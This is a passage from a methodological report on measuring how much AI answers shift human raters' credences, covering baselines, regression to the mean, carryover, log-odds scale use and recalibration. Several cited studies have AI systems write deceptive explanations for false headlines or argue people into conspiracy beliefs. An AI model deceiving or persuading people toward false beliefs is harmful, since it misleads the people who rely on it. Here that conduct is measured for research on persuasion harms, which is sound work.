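The first two baselines usually require the same rater to give two ratings. As with judges of debates, giving the first rating may make her slower to change her mind, because she anchors on it or wants to appear consistent. The measured shift would then be too small. But if she guesses that the experimenter expects the text to change her mind, she may move her second rating to comply, which would make the shift too large.

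Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured the net effect of asking the key question twice. They repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 American adults and randomly varied whether people answered that question once or twice. Effects were slightly but consistently smaller when people answered twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, had found no significant difference in six experiments, but their experiments were substantially smaller. The questions were about opinions on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food, so the effect on judgments of AI answers could be different.

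A first rating makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for much of the variation between raters. According to Jordan and colleagues, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 1,000 people if each gives one rating, but 200 to 600 if each gives two. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the two ratings. If the experimenter compares two groups and adjusts for the first rating, the required sample is multiplied by roughly 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it from 1,000 people to 360. Subtracting the first rating from the second is less precise than adjusting for it, and if ρ is below 0.5, it is also less precise than using the second rating alone.

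When raters all start with about the same credence, their first ratings add almost no precision. In the debates about science-fiction stories, for example, nearly all the judges began close to 50%, so their first ratings could predict little about their last ones.

Whether the extra precision is worth the bias depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a misleading argument raises credence by 0.20, but asking for a first rating reduces the measured rise to 0.18. Credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, and ρ is 0.8. With two groups of 100 raters, the typical error of the estimate, including the bias, is 0.035 with one rating and 0.029 with two. With two groups of 1,000, it is 0.011 with one rating and 0.021 with two, so a large experiment gives a more accurate estimate without the first rating. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the gain in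 precision also assumes the extra questions don't reduce the sample.

*Regression to the mean* can produce a shift even if the text has no effect. Suppose an experimenter collects credences that average 0.5 across many wrong answers, and then studies only the answers that raters first put at 0.1. Some of those reports were unusually low by chance. If the raters report again without reading anything, and the first and second reports have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, the second reports will average about 0.22. Credence in the wrong answers will seem to have risen by 0.12.

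The same problem can arise when researchers select people by their beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) classed 472 of its 789 participants as holding a conspiracy belief about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. If researchers base such a classification on one rating and reuse that rating as the baseline, the selected group's average rating will tend to fall the second time even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by taking a separate baseline rating after selection. A randomised comparison group also works, because regression to the mean affects both groups equally.

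### Comparing different people

A rater who gives only one rating, after reading the text, has no earlier number to anchor on or stay consistent with. But this design requires more raters, and the experimenter can't see how any individual's credence changed. An average difference of 0.1 between groups could mean that the text raised everyone's credence by 0.1, or that it raised half the raters' credences by 0.5 and lowered the rest by 0.3.

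Experimenters can also combine group comparisons with before-and-after ratings. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then talked to an AI system that argued for or against it. Choosing uncertain people avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways. The researchers did not include a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found that beliefs changed almost not at all after people chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Those studies suggest that asking people to rate a belief twice does little by itself to change their ratings in this setting, but they can't rule out that participants who heard a persuasive case guessed what the researchers expected.

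In another design, each rater sees two texts in random order and gives a rating after each. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalyses one such experiment, in which 453 people answered two versions of a question about welfare spending. Using both answers instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

The weakness is *carryover* from the first text to the second rating. Suppose an elaborate argument for a wrong answer raises credence by 0.10 more than a plain one. Raters who read the elaborate argument first become suspicious and lower their next rating by 0.06, while the plain argument has no such effect. The first round gives the correct difference of 0.10. In the second round, the suspicious raters read the plain argument, so the difference grows to 0.16, and pooling the rounds gives 0.13. In general, pooling shifts the estimate by half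 the difference between the two average carryover effects, so it is correct only if they are equal.

Many researchers test for carryover and pool the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test for the effect itself, and that the resulting confidence intervals are typically too narrow. They recommend using subject-matter knowledge to argue that carryover is equal, and reporting how large a difference in carryover would overturn the conclusion.

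### False explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) combines before-and-after ratings with a group comparison. The researchers asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants read feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false", while another also saw an explanation. Each participant received both correct and incorrect feedback. GPT-3, which far stronger models have since replaced, wrote the explanations, and the researchers selected and checked them. Participants earned a flat hourly rate, with no bonus for accuracy.

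The table shows average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the paper's regression.

| Headline and feedback | Label only | Label and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False headline, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True headline, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True headline, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |

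Danry and colleagues report that incorrect labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71. This is the difference between people who saw an incorrect label (2.39) and people who saw a correct one (1.68), so it combines the effects of two opposing messages, like the last row of the tax example. Adding an explanation to an incorrect label moved ratings a further quarter of a point away from the truth.

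We can estimate how far participants moved from their own first ratings. For false headlines, the average absolute change was 0.39 after a correct explanation and 0.68 after an incorrect one. These add up to 1.07, slightly more than the 1.03 gap between the final ratings, so almost all the movement must have been towards the AI's label, and the average first rating must have been about 2.0. Incorrect explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.64 to 0.68 from this baseline. By the same reasoning, they lowered belief in true headlines by about 0.9. The paper reports an overall accuracy loss of 14 percentage points, somewhat less than these figures imply if the whole scale counts as 100.

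Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed ratings more. But a false headline that starts at 2.0 can fall by only 1 point and can rise by 3. Relative to the available distance, honest explanations had the larger effect on false headlines, moving ratings more than a third of the way to the bottom of the scale, while deceptive ones moved them about a fifth of the way to the top. For true headlines, deceptive explanations had the larger effect even on this measure, covering about 40% of the available distance compared with 30% for honest ones.

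The second slider started at the participant's first rating, so the easiest response was to leave it there. Because pay was flat, this may have made all the shifts smaller. How much explanations helped a deceiver also varied by subject. When 610 other people judged trivia statements, an incorrect label raised belief in false statements by 1.19 compared with a correct label, but adding an explanation made almost no further difference.

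### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A rise in credence is misleading only if the answer is wrong, so an average over all answers can hide the harm. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to choose between two answers to each of four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability before and after discussing the question with GPT-3.5. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Their pay didn't depend on their own accuracy, although some knew they could earn a £6 bonus if the same AI answered similar questions more accurately by copying their questioning strategy.

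The raters' average credence in the AI's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. In log-odds, the rise was 1.51 when the answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. The 0.80 rise is the misleading shift, and it would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.69.

The AI's answer was right on three of each participant's four questions, so participants still moved towards the truth by 0.93 on average (0.75 × 1.51 − 0.25 × 0.80). If they had responded the same way to an AI that was right less than 35% of the time, they would have moved away from the truth on average. The overall figure therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and how people respond to its errors. The same caution applies to *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), which scored each change in belief by whether it moved towards the truth. People who received personalised AI responses improved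 more than a control group, but they could have improved on average while believing some false statements more strongly.

The gap between 1.51 and 0.80 can't be attributed only to participants spotting errors. Recchia and colleagues had recorded the AI's answers in advance, but in conversation it sometimes argued for the other side. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants ended up right and the recorded answer was wrong, the AI had supported the right answer during the chat. The 0.80 figure may therefore understate the effect of consistently wrong advice. The questions the AI got wrong may also have differed from the others. Danry and colleagues avoided this problem by writing both a correct and an incorrect explanation for each headline.

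In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and gave three ratings per question. They gave the first before seeing any AI output, the second after reading GPT-4's answer and argument, and the third after about 20 minutes of online research. They earned $17.50 per question. A second wave of 39 people also earned $15 for each correct final answer, which rewarded them for favouring the right answer but not for reporting an exact credence.

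Half of the participants also received AI-written research suggestions, which did not improve their accuracy. Among the other half, log-odds for the correct answer rose by 1.17 from the first rating to the third. About two thirds of that rise (0.77) came between the second and third ratings, while participants were researching the questions. An experimenter with only the first and last ratings might have credited the whole rise to the AI. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for participants who saw the answers but no suggestions. This group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, but its result suggests that much of the improvement would have happened without the AI.

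Research also increased participants' confidence in the AI's wrong answers, even in the wave that paid them for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But online sources may also mislead people on the questions the AI got wrong. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could randomly assign some raters to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. If their credence in the wrong answer rose just as much, the sources would explain the increase, rather than the AI's earlier influence.

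## How scale use distorts a measured shift

The experimenter measures a shift from the chosen baseline by subtracting one report from another, but a rater's reports can differ from her credences. Many raters round their numbers, and they may also keep to the middle of the scale, favour its ends or give high numbers to everything. A rater's report function, which maps her credences to the numbers she reports, describes these habits and determines how large a given shift in her credence will look.

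### Two parameters

A simple report function has two parameters, g and d:

log-odds of report = g × log-odds of credence + d.

A rater with g = 1 and d = 0 reports her credence exactly. Her reports vary less than her credences if g is below 1 and more if g is above 1. A positive d raises all her reports and a negative d lowers them.

*Ubiquitous Log Odds* (Zhang and Maloney, 2012) uses this form to describe how people distort probabilities and frequencies in many kinds of task. Instead of d, it specifies the *crossover point*, the probability that a person reports without distortion. If the crossover point is 0.5, d is zero. According to *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020), the formula fitted the earlier paper's 20 datasets from 12 studies well, although no theory explained why. Those datasets compare people's responses with actual probabilities,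 so the distortions may be in people's beliefs as well as in their reports. This section uses the formula only for the step from credence to report.

The table shows how five raters would report the shift from 0.5 to 0.8 in the tax case. The last two columns use unrounded reports.

| g | d | Reports | Difference | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
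| 2 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.44 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.39 |

The last column follows a simple pattern. Write L(p) for the log-odds of p. If a rater's credence moves from p to q, the log-odds of her reports move from gL(p) + d to gL(q) + d. Subtracting gives

reported shift = g × [L(q) − L(p)].

The constant d cancels, and g multiplies the true shift.

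In plain differences, both parameters matter. If a rater with credence p reports r, a small rise in her credence changes her report by about

g × r(1 − r)/[p(1 − p)]

times as much, and r depends on d. For the rater in the last row, who reports 0.95 when her credence is 0.5, this factor is 0.18. Her report therefore moves less than a fifth as far as her credence at first.

If the experimenter compares different people instead of two ratings from the same person, d cancels only on average. Random assignment makes the average d about equal in both groups, so it largely cancels when the experimenter subtracts one group's average log-odds from the other's. If the experimenter compares lawyers with students, any difference in their average d becomes part of the measured difference.

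### Near the ends of the scale

The rater with d = 3 shows a *ceiling effect*, because she started so high that her report had little room to rise. Her log-odds show the full shift of 1.39 only if she can report 95.3 and 98.8. On a slider with whole numbers, she would move from 95 to 99, a rise of 1.65 in log-odds. If she rounds to the nearest five, she moves from 95 to 100, and the rise is infinite. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

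To calculate average log-odds, an experimenter has to replace reports of 0 and 100 with less extreme values, and the choice of values can change the result considerably. Suppose 90 of 100 raters move from 50 to 60 and the other ten move from 50 to 100. The average log-odds rise by 0.82 if 100 counts as 99, and by 1.06 if it counts as 99.9. In both cases, the ten raters who moved to 100 account for more than half of the total rise. The median rise is 0.41 whichever value the experimenter picks, so it is safer to report the median alongside the average.

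People may also represent a much narrower range of probabilities than the scale offers. Zhang and colleagues asked 75 people to estimate the share of black or white dots in a display, and to choose between lotteries and sure sums of money. A model in which the mind represents only a limited range of log-odds fitted the responses better than the two-parameter formula. The estimated range, expressed as probabilities, was about 0.16 to 0.80 in the dots task and 0.35 to 0.85 in the lottery task. A rater with an upper limit of 0.80 would represent 0.9 and 0.99 identically, so her reports might not reveal a shift from one to the other.

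For the average participant, the two models fitted almost equally well. The limits mattered more for individuals, which is a problem if the simpler formula is used to correct each rater's reports separately. A single g also fails to fit the average pull towards 50 in the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues. When participants saw the details of the payment, that pull was equivalent to a g of about 0.66 at a known chance of 0.8, but 0.84 at 0.7.

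The scale's boundaries may add to the distortion. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (2025) reports an experiment on lotteries in which adding a boundary at 0.5 shifted people's valuations by about 15%. A scale on which raters first give a verdict and then a confidence from 50 to 100 also has a boundary at 50, so the same rater could have a different report function on it than on a scale from 0 to 100.

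### When the average moves the wrong way

One rater's reports at least show the direction of her shift if her report function is stable and increasing, whatever its exact shape. Coarse rounding can hide the shift but can't reverse its direction.

This guarantee does not hold for an average over several raters. Suppose an argument lowers rater A's credence in an answer from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises rater B's from 0.3 to 0.5. Both raters have d = 0, but g is 2 for A and 0.5 for B.

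| | True credence | Shift | Report | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A (g = 2) | 0.60 to 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.69 to 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Rater B (g = 0.5) | 0.30 to 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.40 to 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 to 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.54 to 0.50 | −0.04 |

If the answer is wrong, the argument moved the average credence away from the truth, but the reported credences make it look helpful. Switching to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the true log-odds rise by 0.22 on average while the reported ones fall by 0.19.

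The reason is that each rater's reported shift in log-odds is her g multiplied by her true shift. The average of a product is

average g × average true shift + covariance of g with the true shift.

In the example, the first term is 1.25 × 0.22, or about 0.28, and the covariance is −0.47, because the rater with the larger g moved down. The average report can move in the wrong direction only if some raters' credences rise and others' fall. Even then, the average reported log-odds move in the right direction, apart from chance, if g is unrelated to how raters respond.

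Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but g and the shift can still be related within each group. The most emphatic raters may be the ones who find an argument unconvincing. For example, a long legal argument might persuade novices, who stay near the middle of the scale, but irritate specialists, who use the ends. An experimenter who sees only a small fall in the average report should therefore check whether many raters moved in the opposite direction.

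One way to check is to count how many raters moved up and how many moved down. This count is correct as long as each rater's report function is stable and increasing. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes a similar practice, using only the ranking implied by each person's scores, for reviewers whose rating scales are arbitrary and unknown. In the example, the count would show one rater moving up and one moving down. But it ignores how far each rater moved, so it can't show that the average credence rose.

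### When the answer changes how raters use the scale

So far each rater has used the same report function for both ratings, but an answer's wording could change it. Suppose a rater has a credence of 0.8 in an answer and reports 80. The chatbot then adds that it is absolutely certain. Her credence stays at 0.8, but the emphatic tone makes her reports more extreme, raising her g from 1 to 2, and she now reports 94. Her reported log-odds have risen by about 1.4, the same as for the real shift in the tax case.

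Cautious wording in an explanation could hide a real shift in a rater's credence. If a hedged explanation raises her credence from 0.60 to 0.69 but lowers her g from 1 to 0.5, she reports 60 both times.

A randomised comparison group doesn't remove this error, because only the raters who read the emphatic text become more emphatic. If the text changes d, then d doesn't cancel either. An experimenter could ask both groups, immediately after reading, to rate something that doesn't depend on the text, such as how dark a grey circle looks. A difference between the groups would suggest that the wording had changed their use of the scale. But finding no difference would not rule out a change that affects only probability ratings.

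Evidence from other tasks makes such quick changes plausible. Zhang and colleagues recount that the 2012 work found the same people distorted probabilities differently in different conditions, even when trials from those conditions alternated at random. Their own model predicts that g will be larger when the probabilities in a task cover a narrower range, and that people discount an impression more when they are less certain of it. If so, a clear explanation might steepen a rater's report function just by making her more certain of her estimate.

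The distortion can also develop slowly. Research on quality of life uses the term *response shift* for changes in how people translate their condition into ratings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) raises the same concern about well-being surveys, where a person's "6 out of 10" may not mean what it meant a year earlier. In an experiment with two ratings a few minutes apart, this slow change matters less than the effect of the text itself.

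### How much raters differ

In the dots and lottery tasks, most of the 75 participants had a g below 1, meaning they overstated small probabilities and understated large ones. About 10% showed the opposite pattern. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* likewise found that most of its 22 participants compressed the frequencies they reported, while a few did the opposite.

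Zhang and colleagues found no positive correlation between people's g in the dots task and their g in the lottery task, and a correlation of only 0.23 between their crossover points. The width of the range that a person could represent also correlated at 0.23 between tasks, but at 0.83 between two days of the dots task and 0.57 between two days of the lottery task. These habits therefore seem fairly stable when a person repeats one kind of task, but much less stable across tasks.

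Studies of confidence have found similar results. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, people did tasks that covered memory, perception and planning-type skills. For most pairs of tasks, their average confidence on one correlated with their average confidence on the other at between 0.21 and 0.39. Some of that correlation may come from real differences in ability. In *Consistency within change*, participants rated their confidence very consistently within a session, with reliabilities above 0.9, but agreement between sessions was mostly moderate.

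The largest of these studies, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), concerns well-being rather than probability. It analysed responses from 3,358 American crowdworkers who used sliders from 0 to 100. It models each person's scale use with a *shifter*, which moves all their ratings up or down, and a *stretcher*, which spreads them out or squeezes them together. These resemble d and g but apply to scale points instead of log-odds. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all the questions, and the rest was specific to certain kinds of question.

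When people answered again about seven weeks later, roughly half of the variance in the shifter and nearly 90% of the variance in the stretcher had persisted. Subtraction removes the shifter but leaves the stretcher, which is stable enough that an experimenter might measure it once and reuse the estimate, provided it comes from a similar kind of question.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, applied the log-odds formula to judgments of an AI system. They told 200 participants how confident the AI was in each of 50 predictions, and participants judged whether it was right. The average slope at the start was 0.69, with a standard deviation of 1.8. This slope relates the AI's stated confidence to how often participants judged the AI correct, so it isn't a report function. It combines their trust in the stated confidence with any randomness in their verdicts. But the results show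 how quickly a fitted slope can change. In one condition, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Participants who learned this pattern ended with an average slope of −2.15, while the 44% who didn't learn it ended near zero.

### Standardising and multilevel models

The simplest correction, which needs no extra questions, is to divide each rater's shifts by the standard deviation of her baseline reports over many answers, with both measured in log-odds. Since g multiplies both the shifts and the standard deviation, it cancels, leaving her true shift divided by the standard deviation of her true credences.

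Standardising makes raters comparable only if their credences are equally spread. Benjamin and colleagues object that it does not separate differences in scale use from real differences between people. Suppose a specialist is nearly sure about most answers, so her true log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, while a novice's have a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer then raises both raters' log-odds by 1.39. The standardised shift is 0.69 for the specialist and 2.77 for the novice. Two raters with g = 0.5 and g = 2 would have reported the same figures without correction, so standardising has created the distortion it should remove.

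A common alternative in economics, *fixed effects*, gives each person her own constant. It removes d but does nothing about g.

A *multilevel model* can also give each rater her own slope. It assumes that all the slopes come from one distribution, which pulls estimates for raters with few ratings towards the group average. *Probabilistic Inference* used such a model to study how people differ in weighting probabilities. Another was used for judgments of the AI by Li and Steyvers, who knew the input to each judgment, the AI's stated confidence. An experimenter who wants to learn raters' credences doesn't know the input, so each rater's slope measures only how far her reports moved, which is g times her true shift. The data determine this product but not g or the true shift separately, as with noise in pairwise choices.

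To separate scale use from the actual shift, the experimenter could assume that a given answer shifts every rater's log-odds by the same amount. If one rater's reports always move twice as far as another's, the model will assign the first rater a g twice as large. But she may be easier to persuade, and a study of misleading answers should record that difference instead of removing it. Even if the assumption is true, the overall size of the shifts remains unknown, because doubling every g and halving every shift would produce the same reports.

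### Rating the same thing

Another approach asks every rater to judge the same thing and attributes any differences in their ratings to scale use. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of an imaginary person's situation that people rate in addition to their own situation. For AI answers, a vignette might describe a user who finds that two textbooks agree with a chatbot's claim, and ask how likely the claim is to be correct.

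The method assumes that raters use the scale for the vignette as they do for real answers, and that they all understand the vignette in the same way. Angus Deaton and others doubt that they do, since people may fill in missing details from their own lives. In the example about a textbook, one rater may think of an authoritative reference work and another of an outdated school book. Their credences would then differ for that reason, but the correction would attribute the difference to how they use the scale.

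Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by adding visual questions, which asked participants to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on a map. These questions leave less for participants to imagine, but they are also further from what the researchers want to measure. People's average ratings on the visual questions had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average ratings of their own well-being, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. Real variation in well-being weakens both correlations, and the higher one may be partly spurious if people projected their own situations onto the vignettes. An experimenter therefore has to choose between questions that avoid this bias and questions that resemble what they want to measure.

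Benjamin and colleagues offer some evidence that the adjustment works. It made people's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 more strongly related to their height in ordinary units. But they found that estimates for individuals were biased and noisy when based on few questions, so they mainly correct averages and other statistics for groups.

This correction can also leave a wrong estimate of how much an answer misled people. It translates everyone's ratings onto a reference person's scale, which makes raters comparable with each other but doesn't reveal their credences. If every rater has g = 2, they will agree about the vignettes, the correction will change nothing, and the average measured shift will still be twice the true shift in log-odds.

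### Events of known chance

To estimate g and d themselves, the experimenter needs items for which a rater's credence is known. Suppose a rater learns that an urn contains 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, and gives the chance of drawing red as 67%. When the urn has 20 red balls, she says 33%. The formula then gives g = 0.5 and d = 0. If her report on the tax answer later rises from 50 to 67, the experimenter can reverse the formula,

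log-odds of credence = (log-odds of report − d)/g,

and recover the rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

Small errors in g change the inferred credence. If the estimate were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the report of 67 would imply a credence of 0.85; if it were 0.6, the same report would imply 0.76. The experimenter therefore needs to test each rater on several known chances, including some near the ends of the scale, where a straight line in log-odds is least likely to fit.

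The correction also assumes that the rater believes the stated chance and reports it as she would any other credence. The second assumption is doubtful because she can copy the number, as participants in the urn experiment could. Copying gives her a g of exactly 1, but it doesn't show how she would report an impression that a tax answer is probably right.

A display of dots prevents copying, but then the experimenter can't tell whether a wrong number comes from misjudging the dots or misreporting the judgment. Habits with lotteries or dots also may not carry over to AI answers. The strongest evidence for this objection is that Zhang and colleagues found no positive correlation in g between their two tasks. But participants in the lottery task chose between options and never reported a probability, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The values of g might have agreed better if both tasks had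 required reports.

Calibration items should therefore resemble the real task as closely as possible. For example, an experimenter could show a rater 20 of a chatbot's answers, mark 16 of them as correct, and ask how likely another answer from the same collection is to be correct. The rater would have to form the estimate herself, though she might still count the marks. The experimenter should not give feedback on her estimates, because feedback could change the habits the items are meant to measure.

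The payment should match too, because risk aversion under the quadratic rule can look like a low g. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) presents a way to correct reports under proper scoring rules for risk attitudes. A correction estimated under one payment rule may be wrong under another.

We can settle some questions about misleading answers without estimating g. If the same rater reads two answers, each reported shift in log-odds is g times the true shift, so the reported shifts have the same ratio as the true ones. If her reported log-odds rise by 0.5 after a plain answer and by 1.0 after a persuasive one, her true shift was twice as large after the persuasive one, whatever her g and d. This works only if neither answer changes how she uses the scale, and the ratio becomes unreliable when the shift in its denominator is close to zero.

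## Miscalibrated raters and which probability to correct

The corrections in the last section estimate a rater's credence from her report. *Recalibration* instead uses the answer key to replace each report with the share of answers she rated at that level that are correct. If only 55% of the answers a rater puts at 90% are correct, every 90% becomes 55%. This helps someone who wants to know which answers are right. But if an experimenter wants to measure how far an answer misled the rater, recalibration can erase that effect.

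Suppose a persuasive argument raises a rater's credence in a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.9, but only 55% of answers with such arguments are correct. She reports both credences exactly, and half of the answers she rates at 50 are correct. Her credence has risen by 0.40, or 2.20 in log-odds. Recalibration leaves the 0.5 unchanged but replaces the 0.9 with 0.55, which reduces the shift to 0.05, or 0.20 in log-odds. In the recalibrated data the argument seems to have barely affected her, although she is still 90% sure of the wrong answer and would accept it at a threshold of 0.75.

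A second rater also reports 50 and then 90. Her credence rose only to 0.55, but she typed 90 because she likes emphatic numbers. Recalibration gives the correct shift for her. The two raters' reports are identical, so an experimenter has to find out which kind of rater produced them before correcting anything.

### Misreported or mistaken

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, cite an older distinction between two ways a stated probability can be good: it can express what the person really believes, and it can reflect knowledge of the subject. The emphatic rater's 90 fails in the first way and the persuaded rater's 90 in the second. Calibration is a separate property. Lichtenstein and colleagues write that if someone gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the assessments.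 But that count doesn't show whether the person's beliefs were miscalibrated or the person misreported them.

Both faults can occur together. If the rater's credence rose to 0.7 and she reported 90, her report is 2.00 higher in log-odds than the frequency of 55%. Misreporting accounts for 1.35 of this and mistaken belief for the other 0.65. The right correction would lower her 90 only to 70, leaving a shift of 0.20.

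Misreporting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the log-odds formula from the last section, a rater who reports a credence of 0.5 as 50 and 0.55 as 90 has a slope g of about 11, so she would report 0.6 as 99. Asking her to report known chances would quickly reveal such a habit, unless the argument's emphatic wording had temporarily changed how she used the scale.

A mistaken credence also needn't be unreasonable. Suppose a rater thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be right on 95% or 65% of its answers. Her credence in each answer is 80%. If nobody tells her which answers were correct, she will keep saying 80%, although she knows the true share is either 95% or 65%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent person who learns the outcome of each event before judging the next should expect to be calibrated. Without such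 feedback, she should expect this only if she regards the events as independent, and answers from one chatbot are not independent for someone who doesn't know how good the chatbot is. Raters who get no feedback may therefore be honest, coherent and badly calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the overconfidence found in earlier experiments was real.

### Does the overconfidence belong in the measurement?

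On one view, whether an argument misleads a rater depends on her actual credence. Her overconfidence after being persuaded is then part of the argument's effect, so it must stay in the measured shift, and the experimenter should correct only for misreporting.

On the other position, whether a signal is misleading depends on the credence its statistics warrant. Since 55% of answers with such arguments are correct, a receiver who knew this would move from 0.5 to 0.55, and recalibration gives the right figure. However, that figure describes a better-informed person who might have read the same text, rather than this rater.

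Fallis and Lewis give some support to each. They accept that a shift in a person's credences can mislead her, but their formal work assumes a receiver who responds optimally to the sender's strategy, so that their examples of deception don't depend on an ill-informed or irrational receiver. This makes sense in a theory of deception, because it shows that even someone who understands the sender can be deceived, but it is a poor reason to ignore ill-informed receivers in an experiment on chatbots, because people who use chatbots are often ill-informed about them.

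Two extreme raters show what each position implies. Both start with a credence of 0.5, and the chatbot is right 55% of the time. The credulous rater ends at 0.95 on every answer, and the distrustful one ends at 0.10. Positive numbers in the table indicate movement away from the truth.

| Rater and answer | Shift in actual credence | Shift the statistics warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous, wrong answer | +0.45 | +0.05 |
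| Credulous, correct answer | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Distrustful, wrong answer | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Distrustful, correct answer | +0.40 | −0.05 |

The second position is hard to accept in the case of the credulous rater, because it implies almost no harm even though she is almost certain of every wrong answer. Under the first position, we count the harm but may attribute it to the wrong cause, since a bare assertion would have moved her just as far. We therefore learn little about the argument from her shift of 0.45, which would be zero if the baseline were a plainer text.

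The distrustful rater is awkward for both positions. According to the first, a correct answer with a sound argument misled her by 0.40. This sounds unfair to the chatbot, but it accurately describes where she ended up, and the measurement doesn't assess fault. According to the second, a wrong answer was slightly misleading even though she moved well towards the truth after reading it. This can be true of the answer as a signal, but it doesn't describe what happened to her.

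Over many answers, the chatbot's output raises the credulous rater's average log penalty by about 0.68 and the distrustful rater's by about 0.62. It would lower the penalty by about 0.005 for a reader who always ended at a credence of 0.55. If both raters were recalibrated to 0.55, the results would therefore show a tiny improvement instead of the much larger harm to each rater.

An experiment on whether answers mislead people should therefore keep the actual credence, but the warranted shift is also worth reporting. In the opening example, 0.05 of the 0.40 shift would remain if the rater knew the chatbot's record, while the other 0.35 might disappear. Telling users how often such answers are correct could reduce the 0.35, but not the 0.05.

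The warranted shift also depends on which other answers are in the set. If the experimenter added easier questions, so that 80% of answers with persuasive arguments were correct, recalibration would give a shift of 0.30 for the same wrong answer and rater. This is appropriate if the larger set resembles what users see, but not if the experimenter chose the questions for other reasons, as Steyvers and colleagues did to spread the models' confidence evenly. In a study that includes only wrong answers, recalibration would change every reported probability to zero.

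A compromise is to estimate the calibration curve, which plots the share of correct answers against the stated probability, on plain answers and apply it to persuasive ones. For example, if 50% of the plain answers a rater puts at 50% are correct, and 75% of those she puts at 90%, the correction turns a rise from 50% to 90% on a persuasive answer into a rise from 50% to 75%, which keeps part of the persuasive effect. But this assumes that she overstated her confidence in the plain answers, and she may have believed those too readily as well.

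### Hard questions and easy ones

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people's calibration depends on how hard the questions are, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. When people chose between two answers and gave a confidence from 50% to 100%, they were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. The same person could therefore look overconfident on one set and underconfident on another, although researchers often treat a calibration curve as a description of a person's habits.

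A rater who always says 75 produces this pattern without changing her behavior. A developer who showed her a weak chatbot and then a strong one might conclude that she had reversed how she uses the scale.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect comes from the way researchers measure it. One cause is that the scale has ends, so random error can only lower a rater's report when she is certain and only raise it when she is guessing. Raters are nearly certain more often on easy sets and guess more often on hard ones, so random error alone creates underconfidence on easy sets and overconfidence on hard ones.

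Another cause is that researchers use the same accuracy figure to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. If a rater always says 75 and would be right 75% of the time in the long run, she might still get 70% right on one set of questions and 80% on another by chance. She would then look overconfident on the first set, which would seem harder, and underconfident on the second, which would seem easier. To avoid this, Juslin and colleagues used separate questions to measure difficulty and overconfidence. In their laboratory's data, overconfidence had fallen by 6.3 points for each 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, it fell by 2.0 points, which was not significantly different from zero. They warn that the errors in two such corrections may add up.

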